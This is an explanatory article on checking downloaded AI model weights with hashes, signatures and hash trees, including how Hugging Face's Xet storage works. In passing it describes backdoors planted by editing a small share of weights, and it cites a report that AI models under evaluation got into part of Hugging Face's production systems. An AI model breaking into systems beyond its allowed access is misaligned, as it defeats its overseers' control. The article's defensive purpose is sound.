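# Verifying the Integrity and Provenance of Model Weights Downloaded from Mirrors

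## What can go wrong when model weights are downloaded from a mirror

An AI model that writes text or code consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and anyone who has both the weights and the program can run the model. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access through an online service. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, inspect, modify and run. A model's publisher is the party that first releases it and whose statements about it are authoritative.

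Many users get open-weight models only from mirrors, which are servers or peers that offer files they did not originate. A mirror's file may itself be a copy of a copy. The copy is usually fine, but a bad one looks the same. A multi-gigabyte file with one wrong byte still has the right name and length, and in most cases it still runs.

### Large files and many copies

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has a little over 70 billion weights stored at two bytes each, or about 141 GB. PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct Files* lists a third-party copy split into 30 weight files of between four and five gigabytes. Some listings count in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger, so the same model can appear as 130 GB on one page and 140 GB on another. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3, which Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its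 Kimi K3*, called the largest open-weight model in the world at that point. Willison (2026), in *27th July 2026*, put the download at 1.56 TB, or about four and a half bits per weight.

Publishers usually post such files on a hub, a site that hosts models under names and versions. The largest hub, Hugging Face, has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, according to NVIDIA, the chip maker that has agreed to buy it. Hugging Face (2026) found that the 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads.

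The video-translation program pyVideoTrans uses a Chinese mirror by default because, its developers explain, network restrictions keep users in mainland China from reaching the hub. They say the mirror has become unstable, with failed downloads, timeouts and limits on requests. Other programs pick a mirror without asking, so a person can get weights from one without knowing it. Uni-Mol's *Weights* documents a tool that tries Hugging Face first and, if that fails, retries with the same mirror. Xinference's *Download Sources* describes an automatic switch to ModelScope, Alibaba's hub, on any computer whose language is Simplified Chinese.

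Individuals also re-upload models. On Hugging Face, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct bigtensor*, uploaded by jsulz, offers Meta's model merged into a single file. The numbers should be the same, but the file matches none of the 30 originals. People who quantize a model, rewriting its weights with fewer bits each, go further and change every byte. *RapidOCR model mirror*, uploaded by DjB314, re-hosts 302 files from ModelScope and describes them as byte-for-byte copies. That may well be true, but until someone compares them with the originals, the only evidence is the uploader's claim.

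Companies mirror models internally to save bandwidth. CNCF's *The problem* (2026), an article from a cloud software foundation, describes a cluster of 50 machines that each need a 130 GB model. If every machine downloads it from the hub, the hub sends 6.5 TB. With Dragonfly, a peer-to-peer program, one machine downloads the model once and the machines share each small piece as soon as it arrives, so every machine acts as a mirror for the others.

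Distributed training creates even more copies, much faster. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-weight model with help from volunteers' computers around the world. The volunteers' computers generated practice answers with the latest weights, central machines used the answers to improve the weights, and relay servers sent each new version, or checkpoint, back to the volunteers. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes Grail, a similar network that passes its checkpoints through cloud storage instead.

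### One model and five mirrors

Most of what follows can be explained with one example. A publisher releases a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 GB in total, and five mirrors offer it. Mirrors A, B and C have honest operators and work properly. Mirror D corrupts data by accident. Mirror E's operator alters the files on purpose. The downloader does not know which mirror is which.

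Suppose D has a bad memory module that flips one bit in every trillion. The model is 1.12 trillion bits long, so a copy from D arrives with about one wrong bit on average, and roughly a third of copies arrive clean. The effect of a wrong bit depends on its position. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, flipping the last bit changes one weight by less than 1%, which has no noticeable effect. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.01 into about 3 × 10³⁶, and the model may well produce garbage.

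E's operator alters the weights deliberately. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security) describes an experiment in which researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights. They attacked a memory component that only some newer models have, so the figure may not apply to other models. As a rough guide, 0.02% of the example model is 14 million weights, or 28 MB out of 140 GB.

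The downloader could fetch all five copies and use the version that most of them share, which would be the one from A, B and C. But this means downloading 700 GB, which takes over an hour and a half at one gigabit per second, compared with 19 minutes for a single copy. It also fails if E's operator opens three more mirrors.

### Hash functions and signatures

Comparing the digests of two files takes much less work than comparing the files themselves. A digest is a short string of fixed length that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common choice for weight files, gives a 256-bit digest, written as 64 characters. In Hugging Face's *Delete folder huggingface with huggingface_hub*, a change record from one model's page, such a string stands for a file of 4,844,633,720 bytes. Changing one bit of the file gives an entirely different digest. Different files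 with the same digest must exist, because there are more possible files than digests, but they are very hard to find. Second-preimage resistance means that, given one file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same digest. For SHA-256, the best general attack takes about 2^256 attempts. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same digest, even when free to choose both. Finding such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts, which is still far out of reach. A mirror operator who wants to replace somebody else's file without changing its digest needs a second preimage, while a publisher who wants to show auditors one file and ship another needs only a collision.

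Anyone can compute a digest of any file, so a digest by itself does not show who produced it. If the downloader takes the digest from the mirror, the mirror's operator can supply one that matches an altered file. Only a trusted digest, meaning one obtained by a route the mirror could not alter, protects against a dishonest operator. In the INTELLECT-2 network, each volunteer's machine computed the SHA-256 digest of the weights it had assembled and compared it with a reference digest from the training machines, but the reference went out through the same relays as the weights. This check catches accidental corruption but would not stop a relay operator who replaced both the weights and the digest. Jaghouar and colleagues describe the relays as trusted.

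A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. The publisher generates two matching keys, keeps one private and makes the other public. The publisher then computes the signature from the private key and a message, which for a model would be a digest or a list of digests. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and without the private key nobody can feasibly produce a valid one for a message the publisher never signed. Google (2025), which presented a signing scheme for models, said that a signature helps users identify the producer and prevents tampering after publication. These protections depend on having the right public key. E's operator can also generate a pair of keys, so a downloader who takes the public key from E along with the file gains nothing by checking the signature.

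### Four questions about a download

The first question is integrity, meaning whether the received bytes are exactly those that the trusted digest represents. D's are not, because one bit was flipped, even though the publisher did issue the release, the release is current, and the published account of its training is true. Strictly speaking, nobody issued the damaged bytes, so it is cleaner to ask about the integrity of the copy and to ask the other three questions about the release that the digest represents.

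Authenticity means that the publisher credited with the bytes actually issued them. Suppose that a stranger trains the 70-billion-weight model a little further and uploads the result, with correct digests and a description of the extra training, under a name one letter away from the publisher's. A downloader notes the digest on that page and fetches the newest version from a mirror. The bytes match the digest, the version is current, and the description is accurate, but the downloader wrongly attributes the model to the publisher.

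Weights are fresh if they belong to the intended release and the publisher has not replaced or withdrawn it. Suppose the publisher finds a fault in version 1.0 and issues 1.1, but E keeps serving 1.0 as the latest, with the publisher's original signature. Every byte is genuine and the signature is valid, but the release is out of date. This can happen through neglect as well as malice. CNCF names stale models as a risk when companies keep copies on shared disks or in private storage. In the INTELLECT-2 run, old weights were nearly as useless as corrupt ones because the system typically rejected answers that came from outdated checkpoints. A machine whose digest check failed moved on to the next checkpoint instead of retrying, since the old one would probably be out of date before a second download finished.

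Provenance covers how and from what the weights were made, and who has handled them since. Among other risks, *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) discusses models whose makers used restricted or poisoned data, or a vulnerable version of the training software. Suppose the publisher of the example model declares that it trained only on licensed text, but a contractor had mixed in pages written to plant a backdoor. The release is intact, the publisher did sign it, and nothing has replaced it, but the account of how it was made is false.

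A yes to all four questions doesn't show that the model behaves well. A publisher can truthfully describe every step of training a model that gives dangerous medical advice. Google says of signing that, if the training infrastructure is sound, each user "can trust the model". That is right if it means trusting that the file is the one the producer made, but sound infrastructure can still train a bad model. Behavioural tests can't replace the four questions either. In a joint paper quoted by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA give the reason: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

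### Who might be behind a bad copy

The adversaries differ mainly in how much they control. D and E are the weakest, and the other three operate upstream of every mirror.

- A faulty mirror damages data by accident. Its errors have nothing to do with the check that the downloader runs, so even a weak checksum will catch nearly all of them.
- A lying mirror has an operator who knows the check and chooses bytes to get past it. The operator can also hold back data, serve an old release, or serve good files to most people and altered ones to a chosen few, but cannot change what the downloader has learned elsewhere.
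- Whoever breaches a hub may control the files and also the digests that the hub displays beside them. Mirrors A, B and C would then faithfully copy the altered files, and all three would agree. The danger is not far-fetched: in July 2026 AI models that OpenAI (2026) was evaluating got into part of Hugging Face's production systems, although Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.
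- An impersonator publishes under a name that looks like someone else's. The impersonator can have a key too, so the signature may be perfectly valid and belong to the wrong party. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) covers one such page, a fake of an OpenAI release that passed 200,000 downloads before the hub removed it.
- A dishonest publisher has the right key and the right name, and signs a model knowing that it is not what the description promises. The cost of making one is low. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery, Help Net Security reports, used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and when they ran it as a coding assistant it handed over a project's credentials once it met the trigger. Had Alibaba done this itself before release, every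 digest and signature would have checked out.

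## Whole-file hashes: what a matching checksum proves

The usual way to check a download is to compute its SHA-256 digest and compare it with one from another source. If the two agree, most people conclude that they have the right file. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Given a file, nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same digest.
2. The downloader got the digest by a route that the mirror could not alter.
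3. The digest of the received file equals that digest.

A matching checksum means that the received file is the same one somebody hashed to produce the published digest. It doesn't guarantee that this is the right file, because that person may have hashed the wrong one.

### Partial comparisons and old hash functions

For SHA-256, resistance to second preimages is the safest part of the argument, but people lose some of that resistance when they compare only the start of the hash. Eight hexadecimal characters carry 32 bits, so a randomly damaged file has a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing, which is enough protection against accidental damage.

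A malicious mirror operator can do much better than chance at matching the first eight characters of a published hash. SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks and carries a running state from each block to the next. After planting a backdoor, the operator can save the state just before the end of the file, then vary the lowest bits of the last few dozen weights without rehashing the rest. These changes barely affect the model. A processor core that hashes 2 GB per second can try about 15 million variants per second, so it will probably find one whose hash begins with the right eight characters in about five minutes. Matching all 64 characters this way is infeasible.

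Some download pages still use MD5, an older function with a different weakness. An ordinary computer can produce two files with the same MD5 digest in seconds, but nobody has a practical way to make a file that matches the digest of someone else's file. An authentic MD5 digest from the publisher therefore still protects against a mirror that substitutes another file, but not against a publisher who prepares two files with the same digest.

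### Where the digest comes from

A digest on mirror E's own page is worthless, because E's operator can replace it along with the file. D is honest and only its memory is faulty, so a digest on its page can detect damage that happened after D computed the digest. If D computed it from a copy that was already damaged, the damaged file will match.

Hubs record a digest for each large file because of how they store models. A model's page on Hugging Face is a repository in Git, a program that keeps every version of a set of files but handles very large ones poorly. An extension, Git LFS (Large File Storage), stores the large file elsewhere and puts a small text file called a pointer in the repository. The Git LFS specification requires a pointer to be smaller than 1,024 bytes and to give the large file's size and SHA-256 digest. It currently allows no other hash function. In the example in GitHub's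 *About Git Large File Storage*, a pointer of about 130 bytes stands in for an 85 MB file.

Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* introduces hf, the company's download program. Its command `hf cache verify` recomputes the checksums of files on the user's disk and compares them with the hub's records. *hf-fetch-model 0.10.1*, a downloader from another developer, also checks SHA-256 digests against the hub's LFS data. If the files came from a mirror and the digests from the hub, these checks test whether the mirror's files match the hub's.

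Hugging Face's software lets users change the hub's address, though, and users in mainland China often set it to a mirror's. The program then gets both the files and their digests from the mirror, so a successful check proves no more than the string on E's page does.

| Where the digest came from | Accidental damage | Lying mirror | Breached hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mirror's own page | Usually caught | Missed | Missed |
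| The hub, contacted directly | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| The downloader's notes from before the breach | Caught | Caught | Caught, for releases that existed then |
| The publisher's own website | Caught | Caught | Caught, unless the intruder also controls the website |

### Pinning a revision

The owner of a repository can change its files at any time, so two people who download "the model" a month apart may get different weights. Pinning means requesting one exact revision. According to Hugging Face, `hf cache verify` accepts a branch name, tag or commit hash as the revision. Only a commit hash pins the files permanently, because the owner can move a branch or tag to a different commit.

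Git computes a commit hash as the digest of a short record. That record contains the digest of a directory listing, which contains the digests of the files, including the pointers. The 40-character commit hash therefore covers the SHA-256 digests of all the weight files. It also covers small files such as the model's configuration, which people who hash only the weights tend to forget. Git LFS allows exactly one valid encoding of each pointer, so the same weight file always leads to the same Git digest.

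A commit hash from a trusted route is thus as good as a list of trusted digests, provided that the downloader's software recomputes the whole chain. Git does this when it clones a repository, and the LFS extension then checks the large files. A program that sends the commit hash to a mirror and accepts whatever comes back checks nothing, because E's operator can return any files. Git's 40-character hashes use SHA-1, for which researchers produced a collision in 2017. As with MD5, collisions help a publisher who plans a deception in advance but do little for a mirror operator.

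### Checking by hand

A manual check usually goes like this:

1. Open the publisher's repository on the hub itself, not through the mirror, and copy the commit hash and the SHA-256 digest of each weight file.
2. Download the files from whichever mirror is fastest.
3. Run a hashing program on each file: sha256sum on Linux, shasum -a 256 on a Mac, Get-FileHash on Windows.
4. Compare all 64 characters, preferably with a program. The -c option of sha256sum reads a list of digests and does the comparison.
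5. Make sure that no file is missing and that there are no extra ones.
6. Load those same files, from the same place.

If a downloaded weight file is only 130 bytes long, it is a Git LFS pointer, not the weights, and its digest won't match the published one.

People often skip checking for extra files. A digest covers only one file, so a mirror operator could leave every weight file intact and add a script that the loading program runs. The `hf cache verify` command has options to fail on missing files and on extra files, but both are off by default.

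Loading the same files that were checked matters because the weights can change between the check and their use. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes how this can happen inside a single computer. The main processor hashes the model and then copies it to the graphics processor (GPU) that will run it. An attacker with access to the GPU's memory, or to the connection between the two processors, can alter the weights after the check. A more ordinary case is a shared folder, where other people with write access can change the files before they are loaded.

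### Asking several mirrors

A downloader with no trusted digest can ask all five mirrors for a file's digest, adopt the most common answer, download the file from any one of them and hash it. This takes far less bandwidth than downloading five full copies of the model to compare. If mirror E gives a false digest, the other mirrors outvote it. If E gives the common digest but sends an altered file, the downloader's own hash won't match. The method relies on most of the mirrors being honest and having got their copies separately.

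The second half of that assumption is the weaker one. Suppose each of the five mirrors has a one in ten chance of offering an altered file. If the mirrors are independent, the chance that at least three are bad is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9%, and the bad files would also have to be altered in the same way to form a majority. But if A, B and C all copy from one upstream server that has a one in ten chance of being bad, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, no better than choosing a single mirror. Accidental errors almost never produce identical files, so mirrors that agree very probably have copies from a common source, but that source may itself have been bad.

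A stricter rule is to stop whenever two mirrors disagree. An attacker must then control all five to get a bad file accepted, but one bad mirror can block the download, which would happen 41% of the time with the independent mirrors above. Sources of a different kind, such as a colleague's copy from last year or a digest in the publisher's technical paper, help more than extra mirrors do.

### The Pythia-2.8B checkpoints

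Pythia is a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released for studying how models change during training. According to EleutherAI's *pythia 6.9b*, each model comes with 154 intermediate checkpoints, stored on Hugging Face as branches. Each size has two versions, one trained on a text collection called the Pile and one on the Pile with duplicates removed. A researcher who wants the model as it stood after 1,000 training steps downloads the branch labeled for that step.

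*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied six Pythia sizes at eight checkpoints each. Before using any weights, the study's software hashed the weight content of every checkpoint and required all the hashes within one model to differ. Training had changed the weights between checkpoints, so two equal hashes would mean that at least one label was wrong. The 2.8-billion-weight model failed the check because files labeled as different checkpoints contained identical weights. Checking file sizes or loading the model would not have revealed this, since every file was a working model of the right shape. Xun set the files aside and pinned a revision that passed.

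W. Li's *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (2026) identifies five generations of Pythia 2.8b on Hugging Face. The first two have no noticeable faults. In the third, every checkpoint is a copy of the final checkpoint from the earlier generations. In the fourth, the version trained on the full Pile has the same weights at every checkpoint.

In the fifth generation, named simply pythia-2.8b, the full-Pile model comes in several file formats that contain different weights. The single-file formats repeat the same weights at every checkpoint, while the version split into several files holds a copy of the deduplicated model at each step. Two people could download the same branch and get different models, depending on which format their software loaded. A search for repeated weights within one model would miss the fault in the split files, because their weights change from step to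 step, so finding it requires a comparison with the deduplicated model.

The episode occurred in the publisher's own repository, EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b*, although Xun describes it as mirror corruption. The hub listed the correct digests for the mislabelled files, so a downloader who followed every step of the manual check would have found a match. Every faithful mirror would have had the same digests, so a vote among mirrors would not have exposed the error either. Somebody found the fault by comparing digests that should have been different.

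Li adds that EleutherAI is now repairing the files. A downloader who pinned the faulty revision would still receive it after the repair, and one who saved the old digests would see the repaired files fail the check.

### How long it takes to hash 140 GB

SHA-256 needs the result of each block before it can process the next, so extra processor cores can't speed up the hashing of a single file. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that an ordinary processor would take 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each. That is 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, about what one core of a recent processor manages with built-in SHA instructions. At this speed, the 140 GB example model takes 50 to 100 seconds. Spoczynski and Melara also say that a 100 GB model can take several minutes, which implies a much lower speed. This is consistent with processors that lack SHA instructions, which run at around 0.5 GB per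 second and would need nearly five minutes for the example model.

The disk is often slower than the hash function. A hard disk that reads 200 MB per second takes almost 12 minutes to read 140 GB. With a fast disk, 30 cores can hash a model split into 30 files faster than a single merged file of the same size, because each core can hash a different file at the same time.

For most downloaders, hashing adds no waiting time. During a 19-minute download at one gigabit per second, one core can hash the bytes as they arrive using less than 10% of its time. This checks the bytes received over the network. Detecting an error in writing them to disk requires reading the file back and hashing it again.

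Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing on the GPU, so that the check happens where the model runs. They write that this cuts the hashing time for a 100 GB model "from minutes to seconds", but they give no measured speed. They also cite a hashing time of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, or over 1 TB per second, which could only apply to data already in the GPU's memory. By their own figures, a current connection to the GPU carries 32 GB per second, so transferring 140 GB takes at least 4.4 seconds.

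Their method for models too large for GPU memory also cuts the model into chunks, hashes each one and combines the hashes in a tree. The resulting digest differs from the SHA-256 string on a hub's page, so the publisher would have to issue one in the new form. Gan and Ghodsi's *Sentry* (2025), which compares GPU hashing with ordinary signing software on a 64-core processor, also works in blocks. Its default block size is 8,192 bytes, which would give about 17 million blocks for the example model.

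### Weights that change every few minutes

Most downloaders check a model once, but a worker in distributed training may need new weights many times a day and has to check each copy. Volunteers in the INTELLECT-2 run had a direct interest in checking correctly, because the network could penalise a worker for answers that came from the wrong weights. The training machines sent out each checkpoint in shards, which workers could start downloading before the relays had received the whole checkpoint. A worker could run the digest check only after assembling all the shards.

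Hashing 62 GB would take 22 to 44 seconds at the speeds above. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports that sending out a checkpoint in that run took 14 minutes on average, so the check took little time by comparison. But one digest for the whole checkpoint can't show which shard is bad, so one flipped bit could mean repeating the entire transfer.

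Jaghouar and colleagues considered letting workers fetch shards from one another. They note that verifying individual shards, which the next section covers, would have let workers do this without trusting their peers. They decided against it mainly because of the added complexity and the risk of exposing workers to each other. Peers would have seen each other's internet addresses, and the network would have needed protection against malicious workers and denial-of-service attacks. These are good reasons for a network that anyone can join, but they are unrelated to hashing.

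Keeping the relays meant trusting them with both the shards and the checksum, but the central coordinating server could have sent the checksum instead. A SHA-256 digest is only 32 bytes long, and every worker was already in regular contact with that server. The relays could then still have failed or caused delays, but they could not have substituted other weights unnoticed.

Grail, the similar network from Miahi and Belilovsky's sparse-update paper, sends far less data. They found that about 99% of a model's two-byte weights stay exactly the same from one training step to the next, because most changes are too small to survive rounding. The trainer therefore sends a patch that lists the positions and new values of the weights that changed. For a model with 7 billion weights, the average patch was 108 MB, compared with 14 GB for the full model.

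Each patch comes with the SHA-256 digest of the complete weights it should produce. The worker applies the patch, hashes all 14 GB and compares the result with that digest. A digest of the patch alone would not reveal that a worker's starting weights were already wrong. The patches contain new values instead of differences because adding differences involves rounding. Small errors could build up over a long series of patches, and a single wrong bit would make the digests disagree.

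A worker that finds a mismatch goes back to the latest full checkpoint (the trainer publishes one every 50 steps) and applies the later patches in order. It can't skip ahead as in INTELLECT-2, because every patch builds on the weights before it. The trainer also signs a list of file digests, so the storage company that holds the files can't replace both a file and its digest. Miahi and Belilovsky report that every reconstruction passed, which is good evidence that the patches lose nothing but doesn't test the defence against tampering.

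Patches make the download about 130 times smaller but don't shorten the hashing. The paper reports that an update takes 3.9 seconds, including 2.2 for the download and 0.8 for hashing. The hashing time is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, which is a single SHA-256 over all the weights joined together. Hashing 14 GB in 0.8 seconds means 17.5 GB per second, several times what one core can do, and a single SHA-256 can't run on several cores at once. Perhaps the software hashes parts of the model in parallel. With a plain SHA-256 at 2 GB per second, hashing would take 7 seconds and the whole update about 10.

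## Checking a download piece by piece with hash trees

A single digest cannot show which part of a download is bad. If the downloader fetches 28 GB of the example model from each of the five mirrors at the same time, and E's operator has altered E's share, the digest will not match, but the downloader cannot tell which mirror sent the bad data. Splitting the file among the same mirrors again would probably produce another mismatch.

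Hashing the file in small pieces, called chunks, lets the downloader check each one on arrival and know who sent it. But the downloader then needs trusted hashes for millions of chunks instead of one for the whole file.

### A list of chunk hashes

The example model splits into about 2.14 million chunks of 64 KiB (65,536 bytes). The publisher hashes each chunk with SHA-256, writes the hashes in order in a list of about 68 MB, and then hashes the list. That last 32-byte hash is all the downloader has to get by a trusted route. Any mirror can supply the list. If E sends a false list, its hash won't match, and the downloader has wasted about half a second downloading it at one gigabit per second.

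A flat list works well for someone who wants the whole model, since it adds only 0.05% to the download. It is wasteful for a machine that will run only a few of the model's layers, or for a program that reads just the start of a file, because checking a single 64 KiB chunk requires the entire 68 MB list. For Kimi K3's 1.56 TB, the list would be about 760 MB.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets the downloader check one chunk without the full list. Take a file of four chunks with hashes h1, h2, h3 and h4. The publisher joins h1 and h2 and hashes the result to get h12, does the same with h3 and h4 to get h34, and finally hashes h12 and h34 together to get the root. To check the third chunk against a trusted root, the downloader needs only h4 and h12:

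1. Hash the received chunk to get h3.
2. Join h3 and h4, and hash them to get h34.
3. Join h12 and h34, hash them, and compare the result with the root.

The hashes that the mirror sends with the chunk, here h4 and h12, are the chunk's proof. Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so the example model's 2.14 million chunks need 22 levels. The proof for a 65,536-byte chunk is therefore at most 22 hashes, or 704 bytes.

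A mirror can send a false proof along with a false chunk, but the downloader will reject them unless the mirror's operator has found a second preimage of something the publisher hashed. If a downloader accepts a false chunk, its calculation and the publisher's start from different chunks but end at the same trusted root. Each step's output is part of the next step's input, so if different inputs had given different outputs at every step, the roots would differ too. At some step, then, two different inputs must have given the same output, which is a second preimage. The tree gives an attacker about 4.3 million hashes to match instead of one, which cuts the work for SHA-256 from 2^256 attempts to about 2^234, still far too many to be feasible.

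The argument depends on the downloader knowing how many levels the tree has. Otherwise a mirror can cheat without breaking the hash function. In a simple tree, h12 is the hash of 64 bytes, h1 followed by h2. A mirror could send those 64 bytes as if they were a chunk, with a proof one step shorter, and they would pass the check. Designers prevent this by hashing chunks differently from joined hashes, or by fixing the file's length along with the root.

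### Finding the mirror at fault

With a trusted root, the downloader can request different chunks from all five mirrors and check each chunk as it arrives. The operator of mirror E has altered 14 million weights. If they are spread evenly through the model, every chunk contains six or seven of them, so the first chunk from E fails. The downloader discards that 64 KiB chunk, which took about half a millisecond to transfer, and stops using E.

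The operator could instead pack the changes into one 28 MB stretch of about 430 chunks. A downloader who requests chunks in random order would then receive around 5,000 genuine chunks from E before the first bad one, and could keep them.

D supplies 28 GB, or 224 billion bits. With an average of one flipped bit per trillion, there is a 20% chance that at least one of its chunks is bad. With a single digest, a bad chunk means repeating the whole download. With a tree, the downloader fetches only that chunk again from another mirror. A rule that drops a mirror after one failure would then drop D, even though only about one in 1.9 million of its chunks is bad. A more tolerant rule might drop a mirror only after its second failure.

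A failed chunk is evidence against a particular mirror only if the chunk and its proof both came from that mirror over a connection that nobody else could alter. Even then, the cause may be the downloader's own computer. If its memory is faulty, chunks from A, B and C will all fail now and then.

Opening more mirrors doesn't help E's operator much once the downloader checks each chunk against a trusted root. Three extra mirrors were enough to win a vote, but now the downloader drops a mirror after one bad chunk, so a hundred new mirrors can waste only about 6.5 MB. They can still slow the download by answering late or not at all, which hashes don't prevent.

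### How Xet splits and hashes a file

Hugging Face, the largest hub, already stores its models in hashed chunks. According to its *Xet History & Overview*, it bought the startup XetHub in August 2024 to replace Git LFS, its storage system. *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (Hugging Face, 2025) reports that 500,000 repositories and 20 petabytes moved within six months. Denis's *XET* (2026) sets out the protocol as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the body that develops internet standards. It is an individual submission that the body has not endorsed, and it expires on December 31, 2026.

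Xet chooses where to cut a file based on its content, so that the hub can recognise and reuse old chunks. With fixed-size chunks, adding a few bytes of description to the start of a weight file would shift every later chunk and change its hash, although the weights are the same. Xet's software keeps a 64-bit number as it reads. For each byte, it doubles the number, adds that byte's constant from a table, and discards any overflow. Because of the doubling, the number depends only on the last 64 bytes. The software ends a chunk when the top 16 bits are all zero, which by chance happens about once in 65,536 bytes. No chunk except the last may be shorter than 8 KiB, and none may be longer than 128 KiB. After an insertion, the cuts soon fall in the same places in the content as before.

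On data that looks random, these rules give an average chunk of about 62 KiB, so the example model would have about 2.2 million chunks.

Xet hashes each chunk with BLAKE3, a fast hash function published in 2020, in a mode that mixes a 32-byte key into the calculation. The keys are public, and Denis prints them in the draft. Xet uses one key for chunks and another for joined hashes, so nobody can pass off a string of hashes as a chunk.

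The software builds the tree above the chunks by going through the list of chunk hashes and gathering them into groups of up to nine, so the tree is not binary. It ends a group at the first hash, from the third onward, that is divisible by four when read as a number, or at the ninth hash if none is. For each member of a group, it writes a line with the hash and the size in bytes, then hashes those lines together to get the parent. It repeats this on the parents until one hash remains. Groups average about five and a half members, so the example model needs only about nine levels. A proof would still contain around 45 hashes, about twice as many as in a binary tree, because it must include every other member of each group along the way.

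The software hashes the root once more, with a key of all zeros, to get the file hash, which Hugging Face calls the Xet hash.

Sending a separate request for each chunk would be slow. *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* describes a 1 GB file that would take 16,000 requests. Xet therefore packs chunks into containers called xorbs, each holding up to 64 MiB of data before compression and typically about 1,024 chunks. The example model would fill roughly 2,100 xorbs. Each xorb's hash is the root of a tree over its chunks. A file can reuse xorbs from earlier uploads, so if someone retrains only the last layers of a model, the hub doesn't have to store the other layers again.

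A download then goes like this:

1. The client, meaning the downloader's software, asks the hub for a file. The reply includes the Xet hash in a header, as *Getting a File ID from the Hugging Face Hub* explains.
2. The client sends this hash to a storage server, which returns a recipe for the file. Each entry in the recipe gives a xorb's hash, a range of chunk numbers within it, and the length of those chunks after decompression. The server also supplies short-lived links and the byte ranges to fetch.
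3. The client fetches the byte ranges, usually several at once.
4. It reads the short header in front of each chunk and decompresses the chunk.
5. It joins the chunks in the order of the recipe.

### Which checks a Xet client can skip

The recipe does not include any chunk hashes. Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* requires only one check on the data, that the decompressed chunks of each entry add up to the stated number of bytes. Denis also requires clients to reject any chunk whose header has an unknown version number or lists the chunk as empty or larger than 128 KiB. Xet's hashes cover the decompressed data, so a client has to decompress a chunk before it can check the hash. Without these limits, a malicious header could do harm before that check.

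Checking the hashes is only recommended. Denis writes that implementations "SHOULD verify hashes when possible", and in standards documents "SHOULD" means that a developer may skip the check for a good reason. If E ran a Xet server and altered weights without changing any lengths, the altered chunks would pass every compulsory check. The rules are stricter for uploads, where the server refuses a xorb whose content doesn't match its hash.

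Hugging Face's *xet-data 1.5.2* includes a function, separate from the download, that cuts up and hashes a whole file on disk without contacting any server, so that a user can compare the result with the expected Xet hash. *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, from an older release of Hugging Face's Python library, has one function for ordinary downloads and one for Xet. The ordinary one compares the file's size with the expected size. The Xet one passes the expected hash and size to a separate component, so any comparison of hashes has to happen there. Neither function compares SHA-256 digests itself. A downloader who wants to be sure can run `hf cache verify` afterwards or hash the files by hand.

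A client that recomputes the file hash will catch E, but only after the last chunk arrives. Checking each chunk on arrival would require a proof, which the recipe doesn't contain. The recipe does list xorb hashes, and a client that fetches a complete xorb can check it against them, but this doesn't protect against E. The recipe comes from the same server, and the trusted file hash commits to the chunks but not to the xorbs, so E could fill new xorbs with altered weights and list their matching hashes in the recipe. A standard Xet download is therefore no better than a single digest at detecting a dishonest mirror, even though the file hash is built from a tree.

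A publisher could fix this by posting the list of chunk hashes and sizes, with the hashes taking up about 70 MB for the example model. A client could rebuild the tree from the list, compare the result with the trusted file hash, and then check every chunk as it arrives. Publishers of restricted models, which users need permission to download, have a reason to withhold the list. When someone uploads a file that reuses stored chunks, the server requires a hash to show that the uploader has the data. That hash depends only on the chunk hashes and a public key, so a person who knew a restricted model's chunk hashes could compute it without having the model. Denis notes that the server never reveals raw chunk hashes to clients looking for duplicates. This risk doesn't apply to openly downloadable models.

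The rest of the draft's security section covers access tokens, restricted files, privacy and overloaded servers. It does not address who issued a file, whether a newer version exists, or how the client can trust the file hash it starts from. A file hash from a mirror has the same weakness as a SHA-256 digest from that mirror.

### Why one file has two hashes

The hub's page for a large file shows two 64-character hashes, a SHA-256 and a Xet hash. For a 64-byte file in Nbardy's *holycene-diffusers / checksum.sha256*, the SHA-256 begins with daaf3453 and the Xet hash with 41146975. Both are correct. The file is too small to split, so its Xet hash is the BLAKE3 hash of one chunk, hashed again with the all-zero key. Xet also reverses the bytes within each group of eight when it prints a hash. A standard BLAKE3 program would therefore give a third string for the same file.

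A file's Xet hash cannot be converted to its SHA-256 digest, or the reverse, so someone has to read the entire file to compute both. Hugging Face's *Upload Protocol* has the uploader do this and then commit a Git LFS pointer that contains the SHA-256 digest. The commit hash therefore does not cover the Xet hash.

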